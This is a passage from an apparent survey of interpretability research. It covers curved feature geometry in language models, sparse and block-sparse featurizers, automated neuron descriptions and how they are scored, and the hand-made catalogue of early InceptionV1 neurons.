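The points between the days on a circle may also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" shifted a weekday's activation towards the previous day, and "very late" shifted it towards the next. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) argues more broadly that curved structure inside networks mirrors structure in the world, with circles for days, a curved surface for colours and the tree of life in models of genomes. It also argues that people can control models by moving activations along these shapes. Goodfire reports that, in its steering experiments, the geometry of the activations corresponded precisely to the geometry of the model's behaviour.

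Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that weekdays are represented as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases like "very rainy" did. They then took sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

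Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. Given "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved from one day towards the centre of the circle, rather than around the circle towards the other day. Earlier researchers had steered smoothly from day to day, but they intervened close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues intervened in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed in steps.

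This doesn't make the weekday feature reducible, because the definition doesn't require continuity. The catalogue should list it as one feature with seven values in a circular order, without assuming that the points between them have a meaning. Weekdays are also an unusually easy case for the sceptics because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour for later work.

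### How a model counts characters

A quantity with many more values gives a better test. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width. A manifold, in this literature, is a curve or surface in activation space. In their main example, a line holds up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line. But the model receives the text as a list of tokens, without their lengths marked.

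The model starts by estimating how many characters the line already has. Several attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, locate the last line break. Each makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since then, at about four characters per token, and corrects it if the tokens are unusually long or short. In the first layer, each head writes its result along nearly a straight line, but the lines point in different directions, and the results add up to a curve. Heads in the second layer sharpen the estimate.

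The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. A linear probe, which predicts the count from a single direction, still reaches an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so a catalogue based only on the probe would list the count as one direction. If the 150 counts lay on a straight line, either some vectors would have to be very long or neighbouring counts would have to be very close together. A curve through six dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length.

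Next, the model compares the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. Other attention heads do this by twisting one curve relative to the other. If we simplify the curves to circles, with count i at angle ai and width k at angle ak, a head that rotates the count by aε before taking the dot product computes

score = cos(a(i + ε − k))

The score is highest when k − i = ε, that is, when ε characters remain. With one direction for each quantity, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both and has no peak near the end of the line. A single head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish all the relevant distances.

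Finally, the model checks whether the next word fits. It represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model. Removing the six-dimensional subspace did much damage only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the activations with their average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. They also inserted the string "@@" into ordinary prose, and the counting heads attended to it, which disrupted the line-break prediction. In records of code changes, "@@" is a delimiter, and it can make sense to start counting from it. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

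### What sparse autoencoders do to curves

The same study found ten latents that together cover the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, the next from 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. Interpolating between the latents rebuilds the curve quite accurately.

Sparse autoencoders divide other curves among their latents less neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small group of latents spans the whole curve, and the same latents are active everywhere on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group is enough. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and rebuilt known curves from a growing number of latents. They found dilution, since the reconstruction kept improving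 well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions each curve occupies.

On the curve for years, some latents were active only for years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. Someone cataloguing these latents one at a time would list final digits and decades but miss the year as a quantity. Bhalla and colleagues think that curves also explain two common complaints about sparse autoencoders. Two training runs can divide the same curve in different but valid ways, and pushing on one latent tends to move the activation off the curve instead of along it.

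### Learning blocks of directions

An alternative is to make the dictionary's items bigger. In a block-sparse featurizer, which Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, adapted from older work in statistics, each item is a block of b directions:

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

Here D_g holds the directions of block g and z_g holds b numbers. For each input, the method keeps the k blocks with the longest z_g and sets the others to zero. The length of z_g measures how strongly the feature is present, and the position of z_g within the block gives the feature's value. With b = 1, the method is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

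On synthetic data made from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, single blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a sparse autoencoder. The true shapes in real networks aren't known, so Fel and colleagues asked how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label stands for several directions. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 separate directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. But larger blocks need more numbers for each active block, and in the image model DINOv3 the total number of bits was lowest with two to four dimensions per block. Blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used about three on average.

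One block in DINOv3 varies with the brightness of a scene as the sun moves, and another covers a range from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. In InceptionV1, a single block covers curves of all orientations, while individual neurons and latents each cover only some of them. Both are image models, so three-dimensional blocks may be typical of vision but not of language.

A block can also hold only part of a feature, or several features at once. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) repeated the synthetic test with 128 shapes and got an average recovery of 0.77, against 0.36 for a sparse autoencoder and 0.65 for one whose latents they grouped afterwards. Some shapes still split across two blocks, and which ones did so varied between training runs. Using exactly as many blocks as shapes didn't help. Blocks also merged features, sometimes combining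 three straight-line features in one block. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for each input raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% on synthetic data, but on real image models Jerpelea and Ananthram found most features spread over several blocks.

In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) reduced the mixing by training with the outlines of labelled objects. Language models rated the resulting blocks far more coherent than blocks trained on the same labels but set up differently. The method suits someone who wants an entry for each of 75 known objects. It is riskier for a survey, because the labels influence the findings, although some of the benefit extended to objects whose labels the researchers had held back.

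### Words bound to roles

Even a catalogue of blocks treats an activation as a sum of parts, and a plain sum loses information about how the parts fit together. "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same words. If a network just added a vector for each word, the two sentences would have the same representation.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test an older proposal in which each word (the filler) is bound to its place in the sentence (the role) by multiplication. If f is the filler's vector and r the role's, their product f rᵀ is a grid of numbers, and the sentence is the sum of the grids:

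f(actor) r(subject)ᵀ + f(see) r(verb)ᵀ + f(chef) r(object)ᵀ

Ignoring the verb, we can represent *actor* as (3, 1), *chef* as (1, 2), *subject* as (1, 0) and *object* as (0, 1). The first sentence gives a grid with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the second gives a grid with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Multiplying either grid by the subject vector gives the vector for whoever does the seeing. Without roles, we would only add the two word vectors, which gives (4, 3) for both sentences.

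Zhang and McCoy fitted such sums, followed by a linear transformation, to the activations of trained networks. In small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers, replacing the real activation with the fitted one still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. On sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs, the fit explained over 90% of the variance in the activations of models that produce text embeddings and over 60% in three large language models. They also used the fit to build linear probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions that worked about as well as the usual versions.

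Separating words from roles makes the catalogue shorter. A list of word–role pairs for these sentences needs 159 entries, since each occupation can be subject or object, while the structured version needs 82 words and three roles. The structured version also records that the actor who sees and the actor who is seen have something in common. But every sentence had the same template, and the researchers supplied the words and roles. It is still unknown whether the scheme works for ordinary prose, which has subordinate clauses and pronouns.

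### Recognising the pieces of one feature

The clearest sign that latents in a long list belong together is tiling, where they cover successive, overlapping stretches of one range. Gurnee and colleagues at first saw dozens of latents that were vaguely about line breaks, and the texts that activated them didn't show how they differed. The researchers picked out the ten counting latents by plotting each latent's average activation against the character count in synthetic text. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped responses in open models, and found that automatic labels often missed these latents' role in counting. Finding tiling this way requires guessing the relevant quantity first.

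Joint activation needs no such guess. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model from physics in which s_i is +1 when latent i is active and −1 when it isn't:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

The h terms account for how often each latent is active, so J_ij measures how strongly two latents tend to be active together or apart, given the other latents. A tendency to be active apart is also evidence that two latents belong to the same curve, because latents for different stretches of a curve are rarely active together. The method grouped latents for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a curve nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

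Similar direction is a less reliable sign than joint activation that latents belong to the same feature. Engels and colleagues found circular features by clustering latents with similar directions, and adjacent counting latents do point in similar directions. But in a small test by Bhalla and colleagues, with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, joint activation recovered the groups and similarity of direction did not. Two latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, so low similarity doesn't show that they are unrelated.

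A sceptic can accept all this and still prefer to list the latents separately. Ten narrow latents reproduce the counting curve, and a latent for each word–role pair reproduces Zhang and McCoy's sentences. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) develop this view into a theory in which representations are sums of basic single directions and larger dictionaries recover more of them. If the theory is right, latents from a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches at every larger size they trained, up to 131,072.

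This stability is good evidence that dictionaries don't cut everything ever more finely, but it doesn't show that a latent is a basic unit. The counting latents keep nearly the same ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, yet they are pieces of one curve. The proof that the basic directions are unique doesn't apply to them, because it assumes that features occur in every combination, and a line can't be both 20 and 120 characters long.

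Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions and compare how complex they are. Described in latents, the comparison of count and width is a large table of interactions between two families. Described in curves, it is a twist with an offset. They call the extra complexity of the description in latents a "complexity tax". It is small for weekdays, because there are only seven of them and the spaces between them seem to be empty.

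## Finding out what each unit represents

A network's units are labelled only by position, such as neuron 2760 of layer 28, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. They follow much the same procedure for neurons, latents and blocks. They collect text that activates the unit, guess what the text has in common, try to disprove the guess, and look at how the unit affects the model's output. Then they write a description and test it. Writing the description now takes little effort, but designing a good test is harder than it looks.

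### From activations to a guess

The usual starting point is a unit's top-activating examples, the passages in a large body of text that activate it most. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected these examples for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They kept separate lists for the most positive and the most negative activations. Both lists are needed to describe one of the neurons, whose positive list mentions the east coast and the Eastern Sierra and whose negative list mentions Portland and Puget Sound.

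The next step is to sample weaker activations, because the strongest ones often suggest too narrow a description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared descriptions written from the top examples alone with those written from the whole range. For one latent, the top examples suggested the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The wider sample also contained "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", so the latent seems to respond to the letters at least as much as to the concept. A language model judged which passages activate the latent with 74% accuracy when given the narrow description and 93% when given the wider one.

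For a second latent, the top examples instead gave the better description. They were about food, often leftovers, and that description was right 89% of the time. The wider sample produced a vague description about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. It therefore makes sense to write one description from each sample and keep whichever predicts better.

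Passages that activate a unit share many properties, and editing them shows which ones matter. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a latent that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A researcher could test the latent on "bus stop" and "please stop", which should not activate it, and on "won't stop", which should. Testing only more sentences that contain "don't stop" would not reveal that the second description is too narrow.

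### What the unit changes

Knowing exactly which inputs activate a unit may not be enough to determine its function. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences.

To find out how a unit affects the model's output, researchers multiply its output vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The unit most directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared this with a slower method, in which they held the unit at a high activation on 32 random prompts and recorded which tokens'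 scores changed most. The slower method also captures the unit's effects through later layers. One of their features activates on sentences about competition in business and finance, and promotes words related to war. Neither fact alone would make a good catalogue entry, but together they suggest that the feature represents trade wars and bidding wars.

The last check is to intervene on the unit, most simply by ablating it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used a more specific intervention. To test a neuron described as "years", they gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the neuron's activation with its value on a prompt about a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. If it does, the neuron carries the year in this task. If it doesn't, the description may still be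 right about what activates the neuron, because the model may carry the year in many places. Shone and Dunlap found this kind of redundancy for facts.

### Handing the work to a language model

Choi and colleagues' human annotator needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, one person would need nearly 14 years of full-time work to describe every neuron in the model, and twice as long to cover both signs of activation.

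Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token and write a short description of what the neuron responds to. Using only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on every token of other passages. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for useless ones.

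They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and most descriptions were poor. The average score was 0.151, and only about 0.6% of neurons reached 0.8. Scores were even lower when they applied the method to larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 automated the editing step by proposing possible counterexamples and revising the description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the best descriptions, those that had scored at least 0.8, and found that even these did badly. They had another model list words and phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of these examples. Only half of the text that activated the neurons fit their descriptions. One "days of the week" neuron responded in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday. When the group swapped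 activations, it found no evidence that the neurons represented the concepts in their descriptions.

Among these 300, higher simulation scores didn't go with better audit results (the correlation was −0.1). This is partly because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation, and partly because of how the score works.

### How a wrong description gets a good score

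Bills and colleagues computed each simulation score from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues show what can go wrong with a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score will reveal this only if "2001" turns up in one of the random passages. If a fraction p of all passages contain it, the chance of that is

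1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p = 0.001, the mistake goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

In detection, a model reads the description and a passage and judges whether the unit activates anywhere in the passage, rather than predicting its activation on each token as in simulation. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $588 per 100,000 latents with an open model, compared with about $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation, so researchers can afford to test weak activations as well as strong ones.

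Detection is easy to pass when the inactive passages are random. Few random passages contain "stop", so the description "the word 'stop'" would score almost perfectly on EleutherAI's latent. A harder test uses passages that contain the word but don't activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues also suggest using text that activates latents with similar directions.

In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. The two scores can disagree in useful ways. One latent responds to "is" in sentences like "This is needed because", and is described as responding to verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal prose. This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It picks out the right word in a sentence but gives little help in predicting which sentences with such a verb will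 activate the latent.

In a generation test, a model writes new text from the description, and researchers measure whether the text activates the unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked for five sentences that should activate the unit and five neutral ones, and passed the description if the first five had a higher average activation. This is a low bar, because a description can pass even if only one of the first five sentences activates the unit. Generation is also lenient towards narrow descriptions. Given the description "'stop' after 'don't'", a model is unlikely to write "won't stop", so the test wouldn't show whether the unit responds to that phrase too. Detection is lenient towards broad descriptions, so it is worth using both tests.

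Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of a unit's effect in a similar way. They held the unit at a high activation while the model wrote freely, did the same for two other units, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text matched the description. Almost any unit, if held at a high enough activation, makes a model repeat a few words, which are easy to match, so they fixed how far each intervention could shift the model's predictions.

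Scores on all these tests depend on both how coherent the unit is and how well someone described it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) measures coherence without using a description. In its intruder test, a model is given several passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. A latent that passes the intruder test but has a low detection score probably needs a better description.

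### Better descriptions since 2023

Choi and colleagues improved on Bills and colleagues' descriptions partly by generating more candidates. For each neuron, a fine-tuned model wrote 25 descriptions, and a second model scored them by simulation. The passages that activated one neuron most strongly included a legal notice in capitals, a Russian answer about datasets and an Italian one about black holes. A description about technical information and official documents scored 0.01, and one about particular capital letters scored 0.28. The best description, at 0.86, listed the word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ", a pattern that a person reading the passages for their subject might never have found.

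On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human annotator's averaged 0.55, even though the annotator could use the scores to revise theirs. But the scoring model had been trained on descriptions from a similar automatic writer, so its scores may have been biased towards that style. With a general-purpose model that hadn't been trained on such descriptions, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions stayed slightly ahead, but the scores depend heavily on which model does the simulating, so the rise from 0.151 to 0.61 doesn't measure progress. Of the 25 test passages for each neuron, 20 were top-activating ones. The whole set of automatic descriptions cost about $21,000.

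Paulo and colleagues did the same for latents in much greater numbers, at an estimated $200 per million descriptions, excluding scoring. The median detection score was about 0.74, compared with 0.51 for descriptions taken from other latents. Neurons scored well below latents, even when only the most active neurons on each token counted. Some units scored low because their descriptions covered the inputs that activated them rather than their effect on the model's output. One latent scored only 0.6 on detection, and its inputs had no simple description, but activating it made the model write words about reputation.

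Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same division more generally. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions based on top-activating text passed the generation test 86% of the time, and those based on the tokens a neuron promotes passed 71% of the time. Across the models they tried, the token-based descriptions did better when the judge had to recognise the unit's effect on the output. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests, so a catalogue entry should have a field for each kind.

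A single sentence also describes some units poorly. If a neuron responds to three unrelated things, a description that covers all three tends to be so vague that it covers many other things too. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the work among several language-model agents, which break a rough first description into parts, group the parts into distinct meanings, and revise the description of each meaning by checking it against the neuron's activations.

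Other agents run their own experiments. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes MAIA, an early example that used GPT-4V to propose inputs for a neuron, look at the resulting activations and plan the next experiment. MAIA could also generate and edit images. Tigges and colleagues used research agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested the descriptions in three ways.

The first was detection, where a judge model that had read the description was right 95% of the time against random text. In the second, a model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put the simulated values in place of the ablated neuron. This reversed 73% of the loss increase that the best possible replacement could reverse. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement would lower it by 0.008, the simulated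 values would lower it by about 0.0058. This test is more demanding than a correlation because it weights each error by how much it harms the network's predictions.

For the third test, the agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that they found something that activates these neurons, but they may have missed other things that do. Extreme inputs can also be misleading, as the generated images were for InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron.

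Researchers can also describe a whole activation vector instead of individual units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn a vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. A more accurate reconstruction requires text that contains more information about the vector, but the training doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean. The method helps researchers study what a model represents at one moment. It doesn't produce a list of units, so a cataloguer would still have to work out which descriptions refer to the same feature.

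### Accuracy and rare features

A detection accuracy of 95% may be too low to tell us when a unit is active if the feature is rare. Suppose a unit activates in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and a judge using its description is right 95% of the time, both for passages that activate the unit and for those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 activate the unit, and the judge flags 95 of them. The judge also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 passages. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged passages, or about 2%, actually activate the unit.

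Units as rarely active as the one in this example are common. Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the text. The result depends on how the judge's errors divide between missed cases and false alarms, which can't be determined from an overall accuracy of 95%. If the judge misses many true cases but almost never raises a false alarm, most of its flags will be correct. For half of them to be correct in this example, the false alarm rate has to fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,000.

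A standard test can't measure a rate that low. Paulo and colleagues used 100 inactive passages per latent when they compared methods. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% would make no mistakes on 100 such passages more than a third of the time, yet in the example only about 9% of the passages it flagged would be true cases. The standard test is adequate for a cataloguer who wants to know roughly what a unit represents, but someone who wants to use the entry to find the texts that activate the unit needs a test with thousands of inactive passages, including many that nearly fit the description.

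### How the choice of text changes the answer

All these tests use passages from a particular collection, and a different collection can suggest a different meaning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have had a clear and confident description of unit 221 in the last layer, but the description would have depended on the collection. The questions from the website Quora that most activated the unit were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with dates and reported events such as an air battle in 1940, and the sentences from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

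The researchers then asked pairs of annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets and 14% of the random ones. Across four collections, each unit showed 2.5 different patterns on average. But the annotators did just as well with random directions in BERT's activation space, where both found a pattern 82% of the time.

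Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mostly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close to each other and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ between collections. The annotators probably imagined some of the patterns, since one found almost three times as many per set as another.

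"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" is good evidence against trusting a unit's top ten examples when they all come from one source. It is weaker evidence against neurons being meaningful, because its "neurons" are coordinates of the output vector of BERT's last layer, not hidden units of an MLP. There was little reason to expect those coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions.

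The activation values offer a partial remedy. When the researchers compared the ten strongest activations in one collection with the ten strongest in another, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, one collection's top examples all activated the unit more weakly than the other's. A cataloguer who pools the collections and keeps the original activation values can see which pattern the unit responds to most strongly, and sample the weaker ones separately.

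In November 2026, testingthewaters raised this general worry about Goodfire's results, arguing that the choice of prompts and documents determines how interpretable a network looks. People want interpretability largely to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on familiar text prove little. The post suggests testing whether a description predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. This test is hard to pass for a description of a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*, because anyone reading the passage can see that it is about the *Titanic*.

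When Paulo and colleagues gathered activations from a different large text collection, the median detection score rose only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76. That is mildly reassuring, but both collections are broad mixtures of ordinary text, very different from the gibberish and jailbreak prompts that testingthewaters has in mind. The change of text had a much larger effect on which latents the researchers could describe. In their largest dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of latents never activated on the first collection, compared with 1% on the second.

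A latent that never activates on the sampled text has no top examples, but it still has an output vector. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described such latents based on the tokens their output vectors promote, then used the descriptions to find text that activated some of them.

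## Kinds of features in image networks

The most complete hand-made catalogue of features covers the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Chris Olah's group at OpenAI published it in 2020, before automatic descriptions existed. It grew out of Olah's attempt to think at least briefly about every neuron in the network.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in a picture, and its activations form a map of where its pattern occurs. For each neuron, the group looked at photographs and synthetic images that excite it, the neurons that feed into it, and the neurons in the next layer that use it. The group placed neurons in the same family if they seemed to detect small variations of one thing, such as the same edge at different angles. It studied a few families for months,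 but many neurons for only a few minutes. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, from the same year, Olah estimated that the group had covered about 80% of early vision. Of the roughly 10,000 neurons in the network, the group understood about 3,000 quite well.

### From edges to heads

Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors make up 85% of the 64 neurons in the first layer, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of the catalogue. Gabor filters respond to an edge or stripe at one angle, and colour-contrast detectors respond to one colour next to a nearly complementary one. The filters are messier than in other vision models, and the group suspected that the training signal had hardly reached the early layers.

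The second layer, which also has 64 neurons, contains complex Gabor filters. These too detect edges at one angle, but their response depends much less on the edge's exact position or which side of it is dark. The third layer has 192 neurons, and about a quarter of them respond most strongly to a single long line. Others detect tiny curves, corners, textures, or a patch of one colour surrounded by another.

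The fourth layer (256 neurons) is much more varied. It has proper curve detectors, detectors for small circles and triangles, and neurons that respond to the absence of colour. The fifth (480 neurons) adds detectors for spirals, S-shapes, boundaries between objects, and fur that parts in a particular direction, as well as crude detectors for very small heads. The fur detectors probably exist because the training pictures include more than a hundred breeds of dog.

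The group had the most trouble with the fifth layer. Many neurons there can't be described simply in terms of shapes and colours, but they aren't yet specific to an object either. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. The label "triangle detector" in the fourth layer is doubtful for a different reason. These neurons respond to triangles, but later neurons often use them just to detect several edges at once, so the label describes what they respond to better than how the network uses them.

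### How one family builds the next

A complex Gabor filter gets its tolerance by adding up simpler ones. Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite weights. One filter in a pair might have activation 1 when the left side of an edge is dark and 0 when the right side is, and the other the reverse. A neuron that adds the two has activation 1 whichever side of the edge is dark.

Olah and colleagues call this pattern a union over cases, and found a more elaborate version further into the network. Over three layers, one set of neurons detects dog heads facing left and a mirrored set detects dog heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to both. A network could have used a simpler detector that responds to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. Olah also says in his talk that when the group removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network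 began to misclassify animals facing right.

Neurons that detect the absence of colour have almost only negative weights from colour detectors, so any colour switches them off. A curve detector gets its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights between two neurons form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position, and for curve detectors the strong positive weights trace a curve. At each point along it, a small piece of curve running in the right direction excites the later neuron. Small curves bending the opposite way inhibit it.

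The grids also help explain why families contain rotated copies. A convolutional network recognises a shifted pattern automatically because it applies the same weights at every position, but it has no such mechanism for rotation. If curves at all angles help to classify pictures, the network has to learn separate neurons for the different angles. The weights of these neurons are rotated to match the angle each one detects. Olah's *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as several transformed copies of one feature, joined by symmetric weights, that arise in training without being designed. Other families vary colour instead of angle. In either case, someone who has studied one member carefully can predict what the others respond to and how they are wired.

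### The evidence for curve detectors

The fifth layer has ten curve detectors, which respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. They are probably the best-studied neurons in any image network, partly because the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading about what it detects. For one of the curve detectors, many of these photographs show clocks, so it could be mistaken at first glance for a clock detector.

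Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated that neuron. The patches with the strongest activations showed curves at the expected angle, but most patches that activate the neuron do so weakly. When the group weighted patches by activation, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the total. The group attributed much of the rest to labelling mistakes, because tracing which inputs had driven the neuron revealed faint curves in patches that Cammarata had marked as unrelated.

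That defence would be weak alone, because it trusts the neuron's response over the human's judgement. Drawn pictures avoid the problem, since whoever draws the curve knows its angle and radius. Simple drawings of curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, while straight lines and sharp corners produced much weaker ones. When the group rotated a photograph that activated one detector, that detector's activation gradually faded and the next detector became active. But a barely visible change in a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so "curve at this angle" predicts the neuron's behaviour only roughly.

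The remaining evidence comes from the weights. Curve detectors take input from neurons that detect lines and smaller curves, and they feed into neurons that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) also built curve detectors by setting the weights by hand instead of training them. These responded much like the trained ones across a range of angles and radii. A mistaken account of how the neurons work would be unlikely to pass this test, though the test can't rule out a rare second function.

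The curve study took months to cover ten neurons, though the group had expected to need a week. The group also said it had understood the basics at first glance. Researchers only have time for a glance at most catalogue entries, and the study offers some reassurance that glances at neurons in early layers are often right.

### An unexpected family

Some neurons respond most strongly to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen of them in the fourth layer, about 6% of its neurons. Each responds most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together they cover the full circle. Nobody in Olah's group had anticipated these neurons, whereas curve detectors were easy to anticipate because biologists had already found them in animals.

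Their strongest inputs come from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one responding to fine texture (F) and one to coarse texture (C), largely regardless of angle. The detector only arranges them in space. Simplified, a neuron that wants fine detail on the left computes

activation = ReLU(F_left − F_right + C_right − C_left)

If the left side shows an animal's fur and the right side shows the blurred lawn behind it, F_left and C_right are 1 and the other two are 0, so the activation is 2. If fur fills both sides, the two F terms cancel and the activation is 0.

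Photographs often have a sharp subject against a blurred background, so this contrast helps locate the edge of an object. Of the 20 neurons in the fifth layer with the strongest weights from this family, eight help detect object boundaries. These neurons often respond regardless of which side is detailed. But the family itself isn't specific to object boundaries, because it also responds where an MP3 player's brushed metal case meets its shiny screen.

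The feature may be less unusual than it seemed. Entezari and Bair (2019) had already described "blur-contrast boundary units" and predicted that the visual cortex might contain them. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* reports that researchers have since found mouse neurons that respond to high-frequency texture in one part of their receptive field and a low-frequency pattern in another. The resemblance is incomplete, because in the mouse neurons the fine texture can shift position while the coarse pattern must stay in place.

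### Labels from a fixed list

Olah's group let the neurons suggest the families. Network Dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts instead from a list of concepts and a collection of pictures in which people have outlined them. For each unit, it marks the pixels where the activation exceeds a high threshold. If M is the set of marked pixels and L the set that people labelled with a concept, the score is the intersection over union:

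IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Suppose the unit marks 40 pixels, the label covers 50, and 20 pixels are in both. The union has 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 pixels, so the score is 20/70, or 0.29. In practice, the method sums the intersections and unions over the whole collection before dividing. The unit gets the label with the highest score, if that score is high enough.

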